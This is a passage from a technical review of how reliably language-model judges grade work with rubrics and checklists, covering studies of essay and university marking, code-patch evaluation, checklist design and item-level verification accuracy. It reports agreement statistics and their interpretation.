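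A judge can also contradict itself when it compares several answers to one question. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair among six answers, in both orders. They measured how often reversing the order changed the verdict, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict has to change.

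Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs, so they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced the two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%. With a 16.1% reduction, a judge that contradicted itself on 40 pairs out of 100 would do so on about 34. Some of the improvement may come from the reasoning involved in writing a rubric rather than from the fixed standard, since another model in the study became more consistent when it reasoned longer. A judge that wrote a new rubric for each pair would be a useful control.

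More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Across thirteen judge models, the less consistent ones also made more errors, but this comparison between models doesn't show that making one model more consistent corrects its errors.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that a more detailed rubric could make a judge look less consistent. GPT-4o graded the same answers in several languages on a scale of 1 to 5, using either a brief description of the scale or detailed rules for each grade. Fu and Liu measured agreement across languages with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. On reading-comprehension questions in 11 languages, the detailed rules lowered kappa from 0.32 to 0.22 when the judge explained its grades, and from 0.25 to 0.21 when it didn't. On translations, kappa stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 under every prompt.

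The drop in kappa is less damaging than it looks. Every answer in this test was a correct reference answer, so the right grade was always 5. When GPT-4o explained its grades, the detailed rules raised its average on the reading questions from 4.57 to 4.67. Kappa can fall as more grades become 5s, because chance agreement rises.

### Where the grading regulation gives no rule

The Thai study also shows that examiners can disagree when a rubric doesn't cover a type of answer. Three examiners trained by the Bar Council graded the same 15 answers, and their alpha was only 0.36. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to one question, where the candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the case.

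The regulation awards 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. It has no rule for a missing citation. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. On the remaining 12 answers, the examiners' alpha was 0.73, close to the three AI judges' 0.79.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel to 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them averaged 5 points or more, near the two generous examiners. Three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.33, came close to the strict examiner. The rubric doesn't say how many points to deduct for a missing citation, but most of the models treated the omission similarly. A designer who looked only at their agreement would have concluded that the rubric was clear, whereas the examiners' disagreement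 exposed the gap. The Bar Council could close it by adding one sentence that specifies the deduction.

A judge may not use the full range of a scale, even a clear one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

### University rubrics and frontier models

The most thorough test of rubrics on recent models gives the least encouraging result. For *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all at temperature zero, mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked out of 100. They tuned the prompts on 153 assignments and kept the other 608 for the final test.

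They wrote 27 prompts, one for every combination of these options:

| Part of the prompt | Options |
|---|---|
| Criteria | None; grade boundaries with one-line descriptions; the university's full rubric |
| Information about marking | None; the share of earlier work in each grade band; the same plus a warning that language models tend to avoid extreme marks |
| Method | Mark directly; consider each criterion and then give one mark; choose a grade band and then a mark within it |

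Every prompt began by telling the model that it was an experienced examiner at the university. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a rubric to a role, but not the effect of the role.

The next table shows each model's error, averaged over the nine prompts at each level of detail. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human mark, which gives extra weight to large differences.

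| Model | No rubric | Grade boundaries | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

Corsi and colleagues' main comparison used the average absolute error on the 146 tuning assignments that every model had marked under every prompt. The full rubric added 1.26 marks to Gemini's error and changed the other two models' errors by no more than 0.06. None of the three models' best prompts included it.

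Gemini seems to have had trouble using a long rubric to arrive at a mark. The full rubric raised its root-mean-square error by about 2.4 marks when the model marked directly, 1.3 when it considered each criterion first, and 0.9 when it chose a grade band first.

The label "no rubric" is also slightly misleading, because the prompts for criterion-by-criterion marking listed the university's criteria by name even when they included no other guidance. Gemini's best prompt was one of these. The result is therefore stronger evidence against long descriptions of each grade than against criteria.

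Telling the models how earlier marks were distributed worked better than the rubric. It reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT-5.4. The warning about extreme marks didn't improve any model and made Claude slightly worse, so describing a bias to a judge doesn't necessarily correct it.

Each model had a different best prompt. The best prompts also differed between universities, and at Cambridge Gemini's best one did include the full rubric. Correlations between the rankings of the 27 prompts at different universities ran from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. But Corsi and colleagues had only 27 complete sets of marks from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham, and they acknowledge that chance could reorder the prompts. These differences are a good reason to retest a prompt before using it somewhere new, but they are weaker evidence that the universities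 need different prompts.

Most of the error also remained under the best prompts. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 3.3 marks for Gemini, 1.2 for Claude and 0.7 for GPT-5.4, while the error under the best prompts was between 8.6 and 10.5.

### Errors that the three models shared

In the final test, each model used its best prompt from the tuning stage. GPT-5.4 had both the highest and the lowest rank correlations with the human marks, 0.67 at Cambridge and 0.34 at Manchester Metropolitan.

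All three models bunched their marks toward the middle. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The average of the three models' marks was 11.6 too high for work below 50 and 11.9 too low for first-class work.

Some of this bunching is a sensible response to uncertainty. If a judge's marks correlate with the human marks at r, it minimizes its squared error by spreading its marks only r times as widely as the human marks. A gap of 10 human marks then becomes an average gap of 10 × r². That is 2.5 marks if r is 0.5, which is slightly higher than the models' overall correlation. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised its average error from 7.39 to 7.58. The bunching therefore largely reflects how weakly the models track the human marks, and a prompt that only widened the spread would not help.

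The models' errors were also strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.78 after Corsi and colleagues controlled for the human mark. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. By the formula for averaging correlated errors, three judges with a correlation of 0.76 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging the models' marks did no better than the best single model at any of the universities. Rerunning the models wouldn't help either, because their marks hardly changed between runs.

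Agreement between the models was a poor guide to accuracy. It was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

Some of these shared errors may actually be mistakes by the human markers. Each assignment had only one official mark, and earlier studies of university marking found correlations between human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. If a marker was too harsh on an essay, three accurate models would all appear too generous. But all three models also gave higher marks to essays with more complex sentences, although sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with the human marks. Claude and Gemini had no rubric in this final test and GPT-5.4 had only grade boundaries, so it is unclear whether a full rubric would weaken that preference.

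### Guidelines that change strictness

The results for school and language-learner essays are more mixed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models, three Llama models from Meta and two models from OpenAI, on three essay collections. A short prompt gave the scale and named any separate qualities to score, such as cohesion or grammar. A long prompt described what earned each score. Both prompts told the model it was an expert essay grader.

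They measured agreement with the human scores using weighted kappa. The last column shows how the long prompt changed it for Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five:

| Essays | Scores per essay | Effect of the long prompt on the five models | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1 | All five agreed more with people | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE | 6 | Two agreed more, two less, one unchanged | 0.32 to 0.24 |
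| DREsS | 3 | All five agreed less | 0.41 to 0.39 |

Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another. Scoring each quality in a separate call might avoid that.

Their figures also support a simpler explanation. On average, every model scored the essays lower than people did, and weighted kappa falls when a judge's scores are uniformly too low. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, agreement rose when the long prompt brought the model's average closer to the human average and fell when it moved the average further away. In the other, agreement stayed the same. For example, the long prompt reduced Llama 3.1 70B's shortfall from 0.39 points to 0.05 on ASAP 2.0 but increased it from 0.66 to 0.83 on ELLIPSE.

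The guidelines may therefore have changed the judges' strictness more than their ability to tell good essays from bad ones. Strictness is easy to correct with some human marks, but changes in it don't explain every drop in agreement. On grammar in ELLIPSE, the guidelines brought Llama 3.1 70B's average score slightly closer to the human average, but agreement fell from 0.20 to 0.16 as the model's scores bunched more tightly.

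### Who writes the rubric

Verdicts also depend heavily on who writes the rubric. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied code patches that an AI system had written to fix bugs in Google's software. A patch can pass the available tests without properly fixing the bug, so someone has to judge whether it is valid.

Three of the researchers each wrote rubrics for five bugs and used them to judge 52 patches. Each then judged the same patches using a colleague's rubrics.

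| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, each using their own rubrics | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One person, using two different sets of rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two people, using the same rubrics | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Two people using the same rubrics agreed with each other more than one person agreed with their own earlier judgments after switching rubrics. In this small study, the criteria mattered more than who was judging. Of these experiments, it comes closest to comparing the effects of a judge's identity and its instructions, although the judges were people rather than models playing roles. The figures also don't show whose rubrics were right.

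The researchers then discussed their disagreements and designed a rubric template that covers the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters who used rubrics written this way reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.31 for the original three using their own rubrics.

Shi and colleagues next had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 bugs, using the bug report and the known correct fix. Developers corrected inaccurate requirements and removed any that would reject a valid fix only because it differed from the known one. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts. Most changes were small, with a median of 276 characters in drafts of about 2,000, but a single wrong requirement can reverse a verdict.

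Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 115 patches using the edited rubrics. Its kappa with the human verdict was 0.75 on patches where three human raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on all 115. Across all 115, it passed 93% of the valid patches, but 35% of the patches it passed were invalid, which is too many for an overseer.

To measure how much the edits improved the judge, its verdicts under the draft and edited versions must be compared with reliable labels. The number of edits doesn't measure improvement, and edits can raise agreement without making verdicts more accurate. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, tested changes in wording more directly. Adding examples to the criteria improved judges' agreement with people by 2 to 4%, while having a language model elaborate the criteria reduced it by 15 to 20%.

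A judge's own rubric can still be useful, as Feng and colleagues showed, because it keeps the standard the same from one comparison to the next. But it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If a model has wrongly learned that two hours is a safe gap between doses of paracetamol, it will write that into its rubric and apply the mistake consistently. Gemini's drafts for the software bugs had an advantage here because they drew on a fix that was known to work.

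### Why the results conflict

The most likely explanation is that the rubrics contained different kinds of information. Each set of criteria in BiGGen Bench applied to one item, and each software rubric to one bug. They could include details the judge might not have worked out, such as which value a variable must start with. University rubrics describe good work in general. At Cambridge, for example, a first-class essay shows "excellent range and command of material". This probably adds little to what a frontier model has already learned about good essays, and it doesn't help the model decide whether a particular essay qualifies.

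General rubrics can still help when they contain conventions that a judge couldn't guess. The Thai regulation gives 2 to 4 points for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning, but at most 1 point for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning. Without it, a judge might reasonably rank those answers the other way round.

Differences in model strength explain less. Two results would fit the idea that strong judges need less guidance. Llama 3.1 70B lost more than GPT-4o when Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria, and the newer models in the university study gained nothing from a rubric. But three frontier models agreed less without the Thai regulation. The five models that Kucia and colleagues tested differed greatly in size, yet all improved with guidelines on ASAP 2.0 and all got worse on DREsS.

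Local marking habits probably matter more. The models' averaged marks were off by 8.3 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge, and differences in the mix of grades explained only 12% of the difference between the two. The same models with the same prompts were therefore less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on work that had received similar marks. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing, or unwritten conventions among the markers, which a rubric can't convey. The distribution of earlier marks reflects how markers applied those conventions, which may be why it helped two models when the full rubric helped none.

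Length is another possible cause. The full rubric made Gemini's grading worse, but short grade boundaries did not, and Yamauchi and colleagues got no worse results when they described only the highest and lowest scores. Yet the long guidelines helped every model on ASAP 2.0. These experiments changed the rubric's content along with its length, so they can't separate the two effects. A test could separate them by stating the same requirements in 100 words and in 1,000.

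## Experiments that split a judgment into a checklist

The clinical studies are a reason to have the judge answer only narrow questions and let code combine the answers. In experiments, such checklists have made judges agree more with one another, but have not consistently made them agree more with people.

### From criteria to a score

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) gathers ten published methods for generating checklist questions into one software library. Some methods generate a new checklist for every task, using either the instruction or a comparison of good and bad answers. Others generate one checklist for a whole collection of texts, using either qualities that experts have defined or reviewers' comments.

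Each question should cover one thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of an item that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. An answer with only one of these facts gets the same mark as an answer with neither, so the paper recommends splitting the item in two.

The judge then answers all the questions in one call to the model, or each question in a separate call. Finally, code computes the score:

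score = Σ(weight × answer) / Σ(weight)

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. If the weights are equal, the score is the share of yes answers. Some methods replace the 1 or 0 with the probability the model gives to "yes".

Suppose a designer adds a fifth question to the paracetamol checklist and words every question so that yes is the good answer:

| Question | Correct answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply give a safe gap between doses? | No | 40 |
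| Does it give the correct daily limit? | Yes | 20 |
| Does it say when to see a doctor? | Yes | 10 |
| Does it warn about paracetamol in cold remedies? | No | 10 |
| Is it free of other dangerous advice? | Yes | 20 |

One wrong answer from the judge changes the score like this:

| Judge's answers | Equal weights | Weights from the table |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong about the gap | 80% | 90% |
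| Wrong about cold remedies | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong about the doctor | 40% | 40% |

With equal weights, any single mistake by the judge moves the score by 20 points, so with a pass mark of 70%, a mistake about cold remedies would be enough to pass this unsafe reply. The unequal weights prevent that, but they double the effect of a mistake about the gap. If a decision rule fails every reply with an unsafe gap, the judge's answer to that question can decide the verdict.

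### CheckEval and TICK

Two methods from 2024, CheckEval and TICK, helped bring checklists into model grading. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, used these steps:

1. People choose the qualities to grade, such as fluency, and break each into parts, such as grammar and formatting.
2. They write a yes-or-no question for each part, such as whether every word is spelled correctly.
3. GPT-4o adds variations and more specific questions, then removes questions that overlap or don't fit the quality.
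4. The judge answers related questions together, and the score is the share of yes answers.

People do the first step because models tended to confuse qualities, for example by mixing coherence with fluency.

Lee and colleagues tested twelve judges on summaries of news articles and on replies in conversations. They compared the checklist with G-Eval, a method in which the judge gives each quality a single score, typically from 1 to 5. The table shows rank correlations with human scores on the summaries for six of the judges:

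| Judge | Single score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The checklist did better than a single score with all twelve judges on the summaries and with ten of the twelve on the conversations. The gains were large for judges that had done badly with a single score and small for the rest. Written reasoning doesn't explain the gains, since on the summaries the checklist also did better for eleven of the twelve judges than a method in which the judge wrote an explanation before scoring.

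Two other differences could also explain the result. The checklist had about 25 questions for each quality, so it gave the judge far more detailed criteria than the scoring prompt did. A count out of 25 can also separate summaries that would tie on a five-point scale. A better control would show the judge the same 25 questions as guidance and ask for one fine-grained score.

Lee and colleagues emphasize agreement between judges more than accuracy. Across all twelve models, Krippendorff's alpha rose with the checklist from 0.09 to 0.48 on the summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on the conversations. The gain on the conversations was smaller by Fleiss's kappa, which rose from 0.34 to 0.45. The checklist figures also seem to measure agreement on yes-or-no answers, which is a different task from agreeing on a score out of five, although Lee and colleagues report that the answer format alone doesn't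 explain the improvement. The small models still agreed poorly when using the checklist, with an alpha of 0.24 on the summaries and 0.17 on the conversations.

Three people also answered the checklist questions for 20 summaries. Their checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with the overall ratings other people had given the same summaries. So even careful human answers don't fully reproduce an overall rating, and better judges would not close that gap.

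TICK, by Jonathan Cook and colleagues, has a language model write a separate short checklist for each instruction. Zhou and Tan reran a version of it on 100 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 answered them. The better answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. Zhou and Tan also ran CheckEval with GPT-5 on 100 summaries, where its correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.54 for relevance to 0.81 for fluency. These results show that the checklists measure something close to quality, but neither test included GPT-5 without a checklist, so they don't show that checklists improve its grading.

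### Using a checklist only when the judge wavers

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They tested GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- a baseline with specific questions about the essential requirements
- a version that also anticipates the content of a right answer, such as the height of Mount Everest
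- a version with half as many questions as the baseline
- a version with one and a half times as many
- a version that GPT-4o criticized and rewrote
- the TICK prompt, without its original examples

The judges did two tasks. In one, they chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs from LLMBar, a test set that includes answers written to mislead judges. In the other, they scored 250 answers from InFoBench, a test of how well models follow detailed instructions, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each judge graded everything ten times. Judges with a checklist answered its questions and then decided the final verdict themselves rather than adding up the answers, so the experiment measures the effect of considering the items.

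Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when it is unsure. They ran the judge ten times on each case without a checklist, and added one only if enough of the verdicts disagreed. In the pairwise task, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% level. In direct scoring, it made no significant difference in any of the 48.

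Checklists helped more consistently in the pairwise task, where grading without one was the worst option for six of the eight judges. In direct scoring, every judge did better with some checklists than with none, and worse with others. No single way of writing checklists was best throughout. GPT-4o did best on both tasks with questions that anticipated the answer, while other judges did better with the rewritten checklists or the TICK prompt.

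The scoring task also had less reliable human labels. The people who labeled LLMBar agreed more than 90% of the time, while the correlation between the InFoBench raters was 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones. Labels that noisy make it hard to detect when one judge is better than another.

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time to see which ones mattered, using Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge. In checklists that had moved scores away from the human ones, about 40% of the items made agreement worse, usually by a small amount. Most of these items still looked reasonable to the researchers, and many matched items that people had written. The researchers conclude that the human raters may have applied unclear standards. Another possibility is that the judge gave valid items too much weight.

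### How accurately judges check single items

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately judges answer individual checklist questions. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing one question with one piece of work. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding agent's actions, averaging about 49,400. Two groups of people labeled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

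They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. A judge that always answers yes therefore gets 50%. The table shows six of the 18 models, with the human labelers' own accuracy before the disagreements were settled:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
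| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human labelers | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as an individual person, but their errors add up when a verdict depends on several items. If a judge is right on each item 89.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every item on a five-item checklist right only 57% of the time. RuVerBench is also easier than real use, because Peng and colleagues removed vague items and items that combined several conditions.

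In one example, a checklist item requires that a coding assistant not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. A user asks the assistant to paste a secret key, and it refuses but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The judge marks the item as satisfied because the assistant kept the key secret, which means it assessed whether the assistant behaved well instead of whether it revealed its instructions.

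In many of the errors, the judge accepted partial evidence as fully satisfying an item, and in others it added requirements that the item doesn't contain. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding records and too permissive on research reports, so a judge's threshold can shift with the material even when every question is yes or no.

Three of the leading judges, Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude, mostly erred on different cases. The average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both judges made, independent errors at the judges' error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. A panel of different models should catch many errors, but fewer than a panel of independent judges would.

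### One call or many

Asking every question in one call is cheaper because the judge reads the work only once. Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the two approaches in a pilot test. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found a large one. They used the same 250 InFoBench answers as Furuhashi and colleagues, with human experts who had given each answer an overall score and also answered its checklist. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge and the experts:

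| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Checklist, separate calls | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Checklist, one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the judges answered all the checklist items in one call, they heavily favored yes. Separate calls brought their answers closer to the human pattern, but the checklist still did no better than an overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting yes answers ignores how much each item matters. The comparison isn't quite even, because they compared the judges' overall scores with the experts' overall scores, and checklist totals with checklist totals. The experts' overall scores and checklist totals correlated with each other at a tau of only about 0.53 to 0.55, so the two formats measure partly different things.

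On student essays, where the judges scored criteria such as organization and word choice, separate calls usually did better, but never by more than 0.06. Some of GPT-4o's scores were closer to the human scores when it gave them all together. Huynh and colleagues also suggest that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complicated, and GPT-4o's results fit this. On the essay task with the most complicated rubric, it had a tau of 0.44 for overall scores and between 0.45 and 0.50 for four of the five separate criteria. On the other two tasks, its overall score did better than every separate criterion. But Llama did better with the overall score even on the complicated rubric, and two judges and three essay tasks are too few to tell whether the suggestion is right.

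The length of the graded work probably explains some of the disagreement about whether to group items in one call. In RuVerBench, grouping items had small and mixed effects on research reports. On the much longer coding records, every judge Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten percentage points. Each item may depend on evidence in a different part of the record, and the judge has to find all of it in one pass. A halo effect may also contribute, as in Sunkavalli's essay experiment. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses separate calls by default for this reason.

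Peng and colleagues also had judges answer each item several times and took the majority answer. This helped more on coding records than on research reports, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes.

These precautions multiply the cost. Checking ten items against an average coding record takes about 49,400 input tokens in one call, 494,000 in separate calls, and nearly 1.5 million with three votes on each item. Reusing the stored text between calls can reduce the cost. Short texts cost little to grade. Lee and colleagues paid about $22, or 1.4 cents per summary, to have GPT-4o grade 1,600 summaries with grouped questions.

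### Rewriting items after disagreements

Disagreement between an AI judge and a person can reveal a badly written checklist item. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. They used a 21-item checklist that covers how well scientific papers report a statistical method that groups people by how they change over time. Five models answered the checklist for 38 papers on post-traumatic stress that experts had already assessed.

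Average accuracy ranged from about 10% on the worst item to nearly 100% on the best. One troublesome item required authors to report the size of each group for every statistical model they tried. The judges often found the sizes for one model and answered yes, while the experts answered no because the sizes for the other models were missing. The researchers split this item into one about the final model and one about all the models. They also replaced vague wording with concrete examples and dropped four items that remained ambiguous.

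With the revised checklist, Fleiss's kappa among the five models and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same papers, and GPT-5 mini's kappa with the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.73. The revised checklist also reached a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.60 on papers about school achievement and delinquency, which the researchers had not used to find the original's problems. They didn't run the original checklist on those papers for comparison.

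Dropping the worst items raises agreement even if rewriting the others does nothing. For example, if judges were right 20% of the time on four items and 80% of the time on the other 17, removing the four would raise average accuracy from 69% to 80%. Comparing only the items that appear in both versions would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of dropping items.

Higher agreement on items didn't always improve the ranking of the papers either. The correlation between the models' total scores and the expert's rose for four of the models but fell from 0.63 to 0.41 for GPT-5 mini, although with 38 papers a change of that size could be chance.

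### When splitting fails

Overlapping items count the same fault more than once, so *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) forbids them in its rubrics. If the paracetamol checklist also contained "Does the reply tell the person to wait before taking more?", one piece of bad advice would fail two items out of six. The designer would have unintentionally doubled the weight of that advice, and the extra item would add little precision if the judge's errors on the two items were correlated.

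A little overlap between questions makes little difference in a long checklist. When Lee and colleagues had people remove the overlapping questions that GPT-4o had missed, correlations with human scores changed by less than 0.005. People removed one or two of about 25 questions for each quality. Each question had counted for about 4% of the score, whereas one question in a five-item checklist would count for 20%.

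Some qualities are hard to judge from parts of a text. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or one sentence at a time. When they rated sentences, their agreement on correctness, measured with a version of kappa, rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, but their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, since a sentence can be relevant only because of what surrounds it. Rating by sentence also took nearly twice as long, though rating three sentences per answer gave almost the same results as rating six. Instructing GPT-4o to rate each sentence did not consistently improve its agreement with the physicians. Splitting by sentence differs from splitting by criterion, but a checklist of local facts would have the same difficulty with relevance.

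It is hard to answer yes or no when a text only partly meets a criterion. Lee and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as texts get longer, because a report may be clear in its first half and confused in its second. Splitting the item works when its parts are easy to name, as with the group sizes in the statistics checklist. Otherwise the designer can allow intermediate answers. *HelloBench* (2024), a test of long texts, has its judge score each yes-or-no question on five levels from 0 to 1. But the judge then has to choose between neighboring levels, and yes-or-no questions were meant to remove that kind of discretion.

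Adding a middle label to each checklist item is a simpler compromise. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) graded whether a chatbot stayed in character. The judge separately labeled the reply's aim, its attitude to the other person and its style as fitting the character, unclear or contrary to it. The score was the average probability that the judge gave to the "fitting" label. On the hardest test, this method raised how often a Qwen 2.5 judge ranked the right reply first, from 36.5% to 68.2%.

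Much of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, since a judge that gives two replies the same overall score ranks neither first. The chance that an in-character reply outscored an out-of-character one rose less, from about 69% to 76%. The method also replaced written scores with probabilities, so the experiment can't show how much the splitting contributed.

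## Studies of whether judges follow their criteria and agree with people

A rubric or checklist can improve grading only if the judge applies it. A judge might instead form a general impression of an answer and then report scores that fit the impression, and agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Rubrics often list criteria without specifying which takes priority when they conflict, for example when one answer is safer and the other is more concise. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can still pick the same answer as a person in such cases by making a trade-off that isn't in the rubric.

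### Reversing a criterion

One way to test whether a judge uses a criterion is to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, supplied the answers. A third, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, which the researchers checked by hand. The judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

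| Judge's two verdicts | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One "met" and one "not met" | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The verdict flipped as it should for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In almost all the failures, the judge decided that the answer met neither the criterion nor its opposite. The judge seems to have a very high threshold for accepting that an answer meets any criterion, which would hide any effect the wording had on its verdicts.

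The judge may also be right to reject both a criterion and its opposite in some of those cases. For example, a reply that doesn't mention timing meets neither "tells the person to wait four hours" nor "tells the person not to wait", which could be written as its opposite. The researchers checked that each opposite reversed the original criterion's meaning, but the test works only if every answer must meet exactly one of the two.

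A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each pair, Mistral wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got both wrong 17.8% of the time and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining pairs. The judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it could barely tell them apart.

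Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model from 2024, so these results probably don't apply to the best judges. In RuVerBench, the best judges checked single items about as accurately as people did.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. They see this as a sign that a rubric's wording influences verdicts regardless of the answer. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, which could also make verdicts predictable. A teacher could look at an exam paper and predict which questions most students will fail, even if the marking is fair.

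Negative wording can cause errors in newer judges too. While preparing a larger experiment, Han and Kim (2026, *Agreement Without Alignment*) tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that requires a reply to ask no follow-up questions. Given a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 output a correct explanation of why the reply should fail, followed by "true" for whether the reply met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake at its lowest reasoning setting. A designer can avoid this by wording every item so that "yes" is the good answer.

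Stronger judges can follow criteria closely, even when the criteria are bad. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had three Claude 5.5 models grade 72 reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems. They had planted a flaw in 48 of the reports, such as a missed weakness or a made-up one. A report passed only if it satisfied every check. The table shows how many reports passed under each set of instructions:

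| Instructions | Correct reports passed | Reports with a missed weakness passed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 75% to 100% |
| Six checks by a researcher | 96% to 100% | 0% with Sonnet 5.5 |
| Twelve checks by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% to 4% | 0% with Sonnet 5.5 |

Opus's checks included requirements that were not in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access, and all three judges enforced them. Without checks, the judges passed most of the incomplete reports, apparently because they had no instruction to look for omissions. The comparison favors the researcher's checks because the researcher knew which weaknesses the systems contained. Still, changing the checks affected the verdicts far more than changing the judge, which suggests that the judges were not ignoring their instructions.

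### The order and labels of rubric levels

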